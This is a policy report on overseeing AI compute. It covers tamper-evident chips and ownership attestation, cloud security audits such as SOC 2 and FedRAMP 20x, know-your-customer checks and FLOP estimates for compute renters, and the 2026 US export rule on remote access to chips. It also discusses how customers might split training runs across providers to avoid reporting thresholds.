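*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, since hardware that nobody can open is probably unattainable. It models this approach on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies declared nuclear activities. One proposed design uses a small supervising processor to check everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, and puts that processor and its connections to the chip inside a protected enclosure.

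Such designs still need research and development. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to reach data centres. It also notes that nobody has published how much the supervising processor would slow the chip down.

Seals and cameras around ordinary servers would be quicker to introduce. They would make maintenance harder, because an inspector would have to attend or approve each repair, such as replacing a failed memory module. A seal also can't show whether somebody copied a server's key before the server was sealed. Inspectors would therefore probably want to examine each server, reset its identity and record the new one before sealing it.

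### Tying a chip to an owner or a site

If customers accept only processors on a list, a key stolen from an unlisted processor, such as one in someone's home, is useless. Intel has published a format for such lists. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel processor belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks the processor identity in the statement against the one in the attestation report and reports the owner to the customer.

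This is close to ready for use. Intel has released open-source tools that create and check the statements, although the format was still a draft in July 2026. Statements last five years by default and cannot be revoked individually, so Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found no announced equivalent for AMD's chips. It also found that Azure and AWS already sign evidence that a machine is theirs, but that Google did not do this for its standard confidential machines, so somebody could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked the same.

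An ownership statement names a company, and a company may guard some of its buildings much better than others. The statement also gives an inspector little assurance if the suspected operator signs it. But the format allows the signer and the owner to be different, so an inspectorate could presumably sign statements for processors it had examined. The inspectorate would still have to make sure that nobody opened or moved the processors afterwards.

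Proof of Cloud, a project backed by several blockchain companies, already sends people to verify which provider controls a server. Checking each processor by hand doesn't scale well, and the project's public register wasn't yet searchable when the Ritual employee reviewed it. *Mind the Gap* proposes automating this check by combining evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre's operator. That could help a customer who trusts the operator's site, but not an inspector who suspects the operator. Measuring how long a signal takes to reach a chip could provide some independent evidence of its location.

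### Unannounced inspection

Inspectors who arrive without warning could open servers, look for added devices and compare processors with the register. Such inspections need a legal right of entry and staff who can recognise a small device on a memory module, but no new technology.

Random inspections would work much better against a device that stays in place than against a quick theft. If inspectors come on four random days a year and open every server, they have about a 1% chance of finding a device that the operator fits for one day, and about a 68% chance of finding one that stays in place for 90 days. If they open only one server in ten on each visit, the chance of finding the 90-day device falls to about 10%.

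The TEE.fail attack takes only minutes, so the operator could remove the device long before an inspection and keep using the stolen key. Inspectors could reset each processor and register its new identity, so that any verifier that checks the register would reject the old key. But without a seal or a camera, the operator could open the server again as soon as the inspectors left.

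## Auditing the cloud provider

Commercial customers rarely inspect a provider's servers themselves. They ask instead for an audit report or certificate from an accounting firm, certification company or government-approved assessor that has examined the provider. These documents are good evidence that an honest provider does its routine security work, but they are much less useful for detecting a provider that lies, and they contain almost nothing about what customers compute.

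### Who examines what

The best-known report is SOC 2, whose criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The provider describes its system and its controls, which are the procedures and settings that should prevent or catch a problem, and an accounting firm examines them. According to KPMG, one of those firms, the examination covers whether the description is accurate and whether the controls are suitably designed to meet the provider's commitments. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months.

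| Scheme | Who examines the provider | What they examine, and when | Do they test operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accounting firm | The provider's controls against AICPA criteria, usually over 6–12 months | Yes, across the period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | How the provider manages information security; a three-year certificate with yearly visits | Partly, by sampling during visits |
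| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | How an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses; same cycle | Partly, by sampling during visits |
| FedRAMP | Assessor recognised by FedRAMP | A cloud service offered to US federal agencies, normally every year | Yes |
| C5 Type 2 | Accounting firm | Controls against criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, usually over 6–12 months | Yes; Type 1 covers only design |
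| CSA STAR | Level 1: the provider itself. Level 2: accounting firm or certification body | Controls against a list from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | Not at Level 1; at Level 2, as in SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 |

A customer learns much less from an ISO certificate, which is a short document that names the scope, than from a SOC 2 report, which describes each test. C5 requires the provider to disclose where it keeps data and which countries' authorities can demand it. The level of a STAR listing matters because Level 1 is a questionnaire that the provider fills in itself.

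FedRAMP requires more technical work. Under its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the assessor must do more than read documents and look at screenshots. The assessor first confirms that the provider has installed what its documents describe, such as a firewall rule, and then that the measure works as intended, in this case that the firewall blocks traffic.

### FedRAMP 20x and the unfinished European scheme

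FedRAMP is moving from its older route, Rev5, to a new one, 20x. Rev5 uses a long list of detailed controls. Each year the assessor examines a core set, plus any control that failed last time, and must cover every control within three years. 20x mainly uses Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes. For example, one entry in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) has the provider keep reviewing whether its security training works.

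FedRAMP released its final 20x rules for most services in June 2026. They replace the low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D. They also add an entry level, Class A, which can build on an existing SOC 2 Type 2 report, so any weakness in that report carries over into the government's certificate.

MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reported in November 2026 that the business version of the AI search engine Perplexity had received the first full Class C certificate. At that point, seven services had Class A certificates and none had a full Class B or D certificate, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification to AI company*. ChatGPT was one of 26 services with a limited pilot certificate, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process.

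The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and Rev5 stays available until 11 June 2027 (FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services with release of 2026 consolidated rules*). Class D, which matters most for frontier models, is the furthest behind. FedRAMP (2026) was still asking for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot in October.

The EU doesn't have a cloud certificate yet. Its planned scheme, EUCS, has been delayed for years by a dispute over whether a certificate should cover only technical risks or also a provider's exposure to foreign governments. *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*, by the digital security industry body Eurosmart, argues that the current law can't support "High+", the strictest level that some have wanted.

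In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would limit certification schemes to technical risks. The schemes would stay voluntary unless another EU or national law required them, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The Commission expects work on EUCS to resume, and the new law would normally give the EU's cybersecurity agency a year to draft a scheme. *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (Karniyevich, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes for political agreement on the law by early 2027. If the agency's year starts only then, a draft would arrive in 2028 and would still need approval. Until a scheme is approved, European customers have to rely on national schemes such as C5 and on the international ones.

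### Reading a SOC 2 report

Suppose in November 2026 a developer is considering a GPU cloud for a valuable model, and the provider sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering calendar year 2025. The developer will find the important parts in roughly the order listed on the contents page of a report published by ANS (2025), a British cloud company.

The system description comes before the tests in the audit report and names the services, sites and software that the auditor examined. If it covers the provider's ordinary virtual machines and storage but leaves out the new GPU cluster, the rest of the report doesn't apply to the developer's workload on that cluster.

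An audit of the cloud provider may not cover its subcontractors. For example, the provider may rent its building from a data-centre company, which then controls the doors and guards. The provider's management can choose between two ways of treating such a company in the audit (US Department of Labor, 2022, appendix). The auditor tests the data-centre company's controls under the inclusive method but leaves them out under the carve-out method, in which case the developer has to ask for that company's own report.

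The report also lists controls that customers must carry out themselves, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave, and the auditor's opinion depends on them. In Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), a sample from a compliance firm, the auditor's conclusion about the design of the controls assumes that subcontractors and customers carry out their own. A developer that ignores this list can't blame the provider's controls for problems that follow.

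The longest part of an audit report is usually a table of controls, tests and results. Auditors may ask staff how a control works, watch them perform it, inspect records or repeat the control themselves. Asking staff is the weakest method, so a developer should check how the auditor tested the controls it cares about, such as staff access to customers' storage.

If a control didn't work as described, the auditor records an exception. For example, one of 25 employees who left may have kept access for twelve days. The auditor can still give a favourable overall opinion if the problem was minor or another control limited the damage, so the developer needs to read the exceptions as well as the opinion. The provider's explanation of an exception often appears in a final section that the auditor hasn't examined.

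Finally, the developer should check the dates the audit covers. The period in this example ended almost eleven months ago. Providers often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but they write the letter themselves and no auditor checks it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking about any infrastructure, suppliers and security staff that are new since the report. At a fast-growing GPU cloud, the machines on offer may not have existed during the audit.

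### How a developer inherits the provider's controls

An AI developer that sells a chatbot to hospitals usually needs its own SOC 2 report. Its auditor won't inspect the GPU cloud's buildings, so the developer inherits the cloud's physical security controls. To do this, it names the cloud as a subcontractor, shows that it reviews the cloud's report every year, and carries out the controls that report assigns to customers.

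| Task | Cloud provider's part | AI developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Guards the site and screens its staff | Reviews the evidence, including any building owner's report |
| Firmware and hypervisor | Installs updates and controls changes | Checks attestation where the service offers it |
| Operating system and AI software | Secures them on managed services | Secures them on rented machines |
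| Stored model weights | Runs the storage and offers encryption | Decides who has access and who holds the keys |
| Cluster network | Keeps customers apart | Decides which of its own machines may communicate |
| Accounts | Protects the login system | Removes leavers and limits privileges |
| Incidents | Investigates its own layers and informs customers | Watches its own logs and informs its users |

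The division of security responsibilities between the cloud provider and the customer varies with the service and the contract. Gaps appear when each assumes the other has handled a task, such as encrypting traffic between servers during training. Both could still pass their audits if neither listed that encryption among its controls.

KPMG points out that a company's management can delegate a task but remains accountable for it to regulators, customers and others, so a company that inherits a control is still accountable if it fails. A hospital may need three reports to follow its data from the developer to the cloud provider and on to the building owner, and each report may exclude the next company's controls. FedRAMP has made part of this chain easier to see. Since November 2026, its public marketplace has listed the third-party resources that a certified service uses and shown which have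 their own certificates.

### What 25 clean samples prove

Auditors often test a control by sampling. If a provider's staff opened 10,000 support sessions on customers' systems last year, the auditor might pick 25 and check that somebody approved each one.

If the control fails at a rate *p*, the chance that 25 random samples are all clean is (1 − *p*)^25. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 11.3%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 11%, but can't rule out a rate of 8%. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean samples, or 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%.

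| True failure rate | Chance that 25 samples include a failure |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% |

Sampling is adequate for routine controls. If staff often forget to get approval, the sample will almost certainly reveal it, and an occasional lapse rarely does harm because other controls back up the first. Two independent controls that each fail 11% of the time would both fail only about 1.2% of the time.

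Sampling works less well against a deliberate breach. If one of the 10,000 sessions was an administrator copying a model, the sample has a 1 in 400 chance of including it. Even then, the auditor might see a valid approval and accept it, because a careful thief would invent a plausible reason for the session. The thief would also try to defeat both controls, so the controls' failures would no longer be independent. If the thief found a way in that left no record, even checking all 10,000 sessions would not reveal the theft. Regular audits did not prevent the 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, in which the attackers used forged login tokens.

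Sampling also works poorly for controls that software applies. Auditors often test such a control only once, since software should treat every case alike. That is reasonable as long as nobody changes the control's settings after the test.

### What audits contain about AI hardware and AI use

The yearly core controls in FedRAMP's Rev5 rules don't mention GPUs, model weights or training runs, but several general controls should still apply to them. Classes C and D require a yearly check of software and firmware integrity, which an assessor could extend to GPU firmware. The yearly list for Class B omits this check. Weights are stored data, so the control on protecting stored information covers them. The controls on network boundaries and encrypted transmission could cover a cluster's high-speed network.

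How much of this an assessor examines depends on the assessment's boundary and the assessor's knowledge. A certificate that the provider checks its firmware could be accurate even if the check covers only the main processors. FedRAMP's yearly lists also include some of the controls most relevant to a dishonest insider, such as extra monitoring of privileged users, only for Class D.

SOC 2 is more flexible, because each provider writes its own controls. A GPU cloud could include one for wiping a GPU's memory between customers or checking its firmware before reuse, and the auditor would test it. But the general criteria don't require controls that specific. A developer should ask whether the audit covered GPU firmware, the management processors in the servers, the links between GPUs and the storage for saved weights. If any of these were left out, the developer can ask the provider to add controls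 for them to the next report.

Standards written for AI mostly address a different problem. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses, including its policies and impact assessments. An auditor can certify that process without counting the organisation's chips. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, October 2026) reported that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had launched a certification for the business risks of AI systems and agents. This may help a company choose an AI product, but the data centre that runs it needs a separate examination.

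The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, published in 2025, comes closer. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, model developers and the companies that build applications, but it too is a security framework. None of these schemes requires the auditor to determine whether a tenant is training a frontier model or serving one, so a provider could pass all of them while hosting an undeclared training run.

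### Who pays the auditor

The provider normally chooses the auditor, agrees the scope and pays the fee, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client. But accounting firms also have licences and reputations to protect, and professional standards require them to be independent. These incentives probably work well for a large provider with a well-known auditor, whose reports thousands of customers read. They work less well in the cheaper part of the market, where a young company may want a certificate as fast as possible.

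According to Mondaq, a whistleblower has alleged that Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain such certificates, produced fraudulent audit reports and fabricated evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this account, and the allegations are little evidence of how common such fraud is. But a customer can't easily tell a fabricated test result from a real one by reading the report.

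FedRAMP limits the problem by accepting only assessors it recognises. The provider must publish the assessor's findings in its certification package without changing their meaning, and the assessor must check that it has done so. But the provider still hires the assessor, and FedRAMP carries out assessments itself only in extremely rare cases. Assessors may also advise the provider they are assessing, unless this would probably compromise their objectivity. An assessor who suggested a fix has some reason to find later that it works, though FedRAMP tells assessors to stay independent enough to challenge the provider's claims.

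FedRAMP also collects a little evidence itself by sending messages to providers' security inboxes every quarter to see whether anyone answers. After the July 2026 test, it demanded corrective plans from providers that responded late or not at all. The test covers only one small duty, but FedRAMP sees the result directly and doesn't have to rely on a report from the provider or an auditor.

Some cloud providers own stakes in their customers, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. These stakes create another conflict of interest, separate from the question of the auditor's independence. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the US and UK were already examining such relationships. A provider with a stake in a customer may overlook that customer's violations, and one that also builds rival models may look at the customer's work.

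A SOC 2 auditor can be fully independent of the provider and still miss both problems, because the audit tests the commitments the provider has made. If the provider promises to keep its own AI researchers away from a customer's files, the auditor can test the barrier, but it has no commitment to test on reporting a customer's undeclared training run unless the provider has made one. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditor, setting the scope and charging the provider for the work. The regulator would need staff who understand AI clusters well enough to set the scope.

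### The providers' case for standard reports

Providers have good reasons to prefer one standard audit to thousands of private ones. If a provider had 10,000 customers and each visited once a year, about 27 groups would arrive every day. Each visit would bring strangers near machines that hold other customers' data, and they might see confidential details of those customers' systems. The provider's security staff would spend their time giving tours and answering slightly different questionnaires.

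A shared audit can be better than a private inspection. A specialist team with several weeks can examine more than a small customer could in a day, and every customer benefits when the team finds a problem. Reports in a common format are also easier to compare.

These arguments are convincing for ordinary customers, but less so for a developer that rents a whole building of GPUs. There are few such customers, each pays enough to justify a special inspection, and standard reports leave out their main risks. EU banks already have such an exception. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for critical computing services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A frontier developer could negotiate the same rights, and a regulator could demand them too. Standard reports would then cover the guards and passwords, so the special inspectors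 could concentrate on the cluster.

### From yearly reports to continuous evidence

Machine-readable evidence could cover the time between audits and replace some of the sampling. Under the Class C rules for 20x, a provider needs at least two automated ways of checking each security indicator. When it applies, it must have checked its whole package within the previous seven days, and the independent assessment must be no more than three months old (FedRAMP (2026)). This evidence is far more recent than the report in the SOC 2 example. An assessor may update an assessment that is up to nine months old by reviewing only what has changed.

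Automation also lets an assessor check every system instead of a sample. If 12 of a provider's 10,000 servers run unapproved firmware, a sample of 25 servers has about a 3% chance of including one of them, whereas a daily report from every server would reveal all 12. However, this data comes from the provider's own systems. An assessor of a 20x service therefore has to examine the software that produces the evidence, since a fault or deliberate falsification there would affect every result.

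Signed attestation reports could make the data harder to fake, and MITRE's 2026 draft offers a vocabulary for auditing them. It classifies evidence by whether it is backed directly by the chip, by the cloud provider's verification service, or by the chip maker's. It also describes three positions a customer can take, from accepting the provider's services to accepting none of them. An auditor could attach these labels to each finding to show readers what they must trust to accept it.

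The labels also show where evidence is missing. A customer that accepts no outside services would have to mark GPU evidence on managed clouds as "not applicable", because that evidence still depends on the chip maker. Neither kind of service provides evidence about software after start-up, so getting it requires extra programs inside the protected machine. The part of the draft on cloud services is advisory and names no products. Providers classify their own services, so an auditor would have to check the labels too.

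The NIST draft IR 8320E, by Bartock and colleagues, describes a procedure for releasing a model's key that could produce useful audit records, though the draft isn't an audit standard. After the key broker approves a request, a separate key-management system applies its own policy. If both kept logs, an auditor could check every release of the model's key in a year, rather than a sample of 25, and look for any machine that received the key while running unexpected software.

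This evidence would be especially useful to the developer, because the developer could run both systems itself and wouldn't need the provider's logs. The prototype isn't ready for that use. It relies on one company, Intel, for the processor, the verification service and the key broker. To keep the demonstration simple, it also skips a certificate check and stores passwords in an unencrypted file, which the draft warns against in real use.

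A regulator may not be able to trust the developer's key log, because the developer may be the party under suspicion. The log would also miss any machine that never requested a key. A server that the provider left out of its inventory would send no daily report either. To find one, an auditor would have to compare the inventory with something the provider doesn't control, such as the chip maker's delivery records.

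## Identifying customers and counting the compute they use

Security audits don't cover what customers compute, but a cloud provider's billing records show who rents its chips, how many and for how long, which is much of what a regulator would want to know. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks make the customer names more reliable, and a simple formula converts the chip hours into an estimate of the computation. These methods can identify a large customer that isn't hiding, but they work much less well when a customer splits its work among several providers or a provider falsifies its records.

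### From a company name to its owners

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the checks that banks use against money laundering. Their scheme would cover only customers that use at least as much compute as the training of models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Suppose a new company wants to rent 10,000 GPUs for a year. The provider would go through roughly these steps:

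1. Record the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members.
2. Find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US definition includes anyone who holds at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it. Record each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.
3. Check these details against government registers.
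4. Ask what the compute is for. If the customer plans to sublet it, find out who the subtenants are.
5. Monitor total use for anything that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as a sudden increase, or signs of training by a customer that said it would only serve a model.
6. Report the customer to the government if it matches an official "high-risk" profile, and keep a record of the decision to supply or refuse it.

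A customer might match the profile because it is on a US sanctions or export list, because its funding is unclear, or because it wants far more compute than today's leading models needed. Strong ties to a country of concern would also count, such as a director's current post at one of that country's research institutions. This could flag many innocent researchers, so it seems a better reason to ask questions than to refuse service.

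Providers usually have time for these checks, because GPUs are scarce enough that customers who want thousands have to book them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. For customers that grow gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before the checks were complete, the provider would cut off its access. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use either a tiny fraction of the threshold or far more than it.

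Identity checks depend on good ownership records. Egan and Heim hoped that a US reporting requirement for beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the US, so providers have to rely more on documents from the customer. A customer's stated purpose is even harder to check, especially if they use confidential computing. But so few customers are above the threshold that officials could investigate suspicious ones individually, which banks and their regulators can't do for millions of accounts.

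Egan and Heim also see a warning in the history of banking. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

### Estimating operations from chip-hours

A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has performed by multiplying four numbers:

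Total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × active seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves. An NVIDIA H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 293 days. The longer run would use about 70 million chip-hours.

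The provider knows from its bills how many chips a job used and for how many hours. It may not know the job's utilisation or its precision, meaning how many bits the job uses for each number. An error in either figure changes the compute estimate a lot. For example, an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

| Assumption about the 10,000 H100s | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
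|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 293 |
| The same, at 30% utilisation | 390 |
| The same, at 50% utilisation | 234 |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, but idle a fifth of the time | 366 |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 146 |
| 16-bit numbers, 100% utilisation | 117 |
| 8-bit numbers, 100% utilisation | 58 |

Changing the precision changes how many operations a chip can do in an hour, but not how many it takes to train a given model on given data. A provider that assumes 16-bit numbers when the customer uses 8-bit ones will therefore count only about half of the computation. A provider can also overcount by using NVIDIA's headline speed for the H100, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. That assumption doubles the peak speed but rarely holds in training.

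Bills alone can show that a customer has stayed below a threshold, because no job can run faster than the chip's peak. If a customer has rented 10,000 H100s for 50 days, it can't have reached 10^26 FLOP on them, even with 8-bit numbers. But if it has rented them for 200 days, the provider needs to measure utilisation or ask the customer for an explanation.

The count also includes compute used outside the final training run. Egan and Heim note that developers usually experiment and repeat parts of the work, so total use may be two to four times that of the final run. A customer that has used 10^26 FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the customer also serves models on the same chips, the final run's share of the total is even smaller.

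The formula also shows how much notice the warnings would give. At 40% utilisation, a customer with 10,000 H100s would reach 50% of a 10^26 threshold on day 146 and 80% on day 234. The provider would then have about 59 days to finish its checks. With a threshold of 10^25, the second warning would come on day 23 and leave six days. For a threshold that low, the provider should complete its checks before the job starts.

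### US rules before November 2026

The US has never adopted a scheme quite like Egan and Heim's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) came closest. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, and directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule for cloud providers. The rule proposed in January 2024 would have required US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* criticised the definition of such models as somewhat circular and vague.

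President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when the cloud rule was still a proposal. The duty to report training runs lost its basis when the order was revoked. The identity checks were also based on an order against malicious hacking that Trump issued in his first term, so the Commerce Department could still finish that part of the rule.

Since then, US policy on rented compute has developed through export controls, which depend more on where a customer is headquartered than on what it trains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is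 in China, wherever those companies are located.

Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of advanced US chips. Demand fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres to supply computing power to Chinese customers.

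In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licences. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS also warned suppliers, without imposing a ban, about cloud companies that train models for customers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS said suppliers should treat this as a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China.

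### The 12-million trigger

BIS went much further with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. This type of rule applies immediately, while the public can still comment, and comments on this one are open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

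A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

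A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the speed but halves the bits per operation, so the TPP is almost the same. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore about 758 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, gives about 750.

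TPP measures capacity, while the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and Egan and Heim's scheme measure total computation. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the trigger notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

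Two provisions make it harder to stay below the trigger by splitting an order. The first adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Japan, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator's supplier needs a licence.

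The second provision also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre needs to find out about the Chinese company as well.

| Party | Main duties under the rule |
|---|---|
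| Chip or server supplier | Ask about the data centre's customers and keep records of its KYC checks; get a licence where necessary; warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one |
| Foreign data-centre operator | Check who owns or controls its customers; get a licence before starting to provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP |
| Operator already doing so | Get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |

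A supplier can't avoid these duties by not asking. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

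The control can also apply to chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission to start using them for restricted customers above the trigger. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

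The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as a response to what many saw as a gap in BIS's powers. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and WilmerHale considers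 it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS's best defence is probably that it still regulates hardware. The licence requirement applies to the delivery of chips for a particular use, which is a familiar kind of export control. But BIS also treats a change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same rack and only the customer changes. That interpretation looks more vulnerable in court.

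BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters, and BIS now says this includes a company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and many companies in the region had reasonably assumed that renting was legal.

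The transition is also unclear. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift or how much computing power is "significant" enough to require one. An operator with a Chinese customer just below 12 million TPP will presumably assume it doesn't need a licence.

Even if the rule survives, it leaves a large gap in the oversight of dangerous training runs. It applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the US. It also doesn't require a provider to report an American or European customer that trains a frontier model for itself.

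### Splitting a large job into small ones

Compute structuring means splitting up a training run to stay below a reporting threshold, much as bank customers made several smaller transactions to stay below a $10,000 threshold. A customer might open several accounts with one provider, use several providers, or have several shell companies place the orders.

A single provider can often detect a customer that splits a job across several accounts. The accounts may share an owner, a payment method or a network address, and providers already look for customers who open extra accounts to get round their terms. A customer that splits the job across five providers is much harder to detect. If each supplies 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.25 × 10^26, but each provider sees only its own fifth, which is well below a 10^26 threshold.

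In 2023, Egan and Heim could still argue that technical problems would discourage splitting a training run across clusters, because developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections. Each copy of a 400-billion-weight model produces 800 gigabytes of adjustments per training step, which would take 64 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the arithmetic for a step takes only a few seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting.

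Newer training methods have weakened this barrier. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. In tests on small models with eight groups, it worked as well as ordinary training and exchanged about 500 times less data. For the 400-billion-weight model, the same reduction would cut the average wait per step from 64 seconds to about 0.13 seconds.

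The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. Training on a trillion tokens, at about six operations per weight per token, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. This is good evidence that training can be spread over distant sites, but much weaker evidence that a developer could secretly train a frontier model this way. The developer would have to coordinate thousands of chips at each site, pay several providers and keep many more people quiet.

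The linked-data-centre provision may not solve the problem either. It clearly covers one operator that joins its own sites into a single system, but less clearly covers two unrelated operators when a customer connects their machines with its own software. The duty to get a licence depends on what the supplier knows, and neither operator would necessarily know about the other.

A regulator could make it less attractive to split a workload across identities by requiring providers to keep records on customers whose compute use is well below the threshold for a full investigation. If recording started at 1% of that threshold, for example, a customer whose total use reached the threshold would need more than 100 identities to stay out of the records altogether. But providers would have to keep records on many more ordinary customers.

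### Comparing records between providers

Cloud providers could identify the customers they share without exchanging full customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common. In one version, each provider scrambles its customers' tax numbers with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The result is the same whichever key is applied first, so a customer on both lists produces the same doubly scrambled number. The providers can then discuss that customer and learn almost nothing about the rest.

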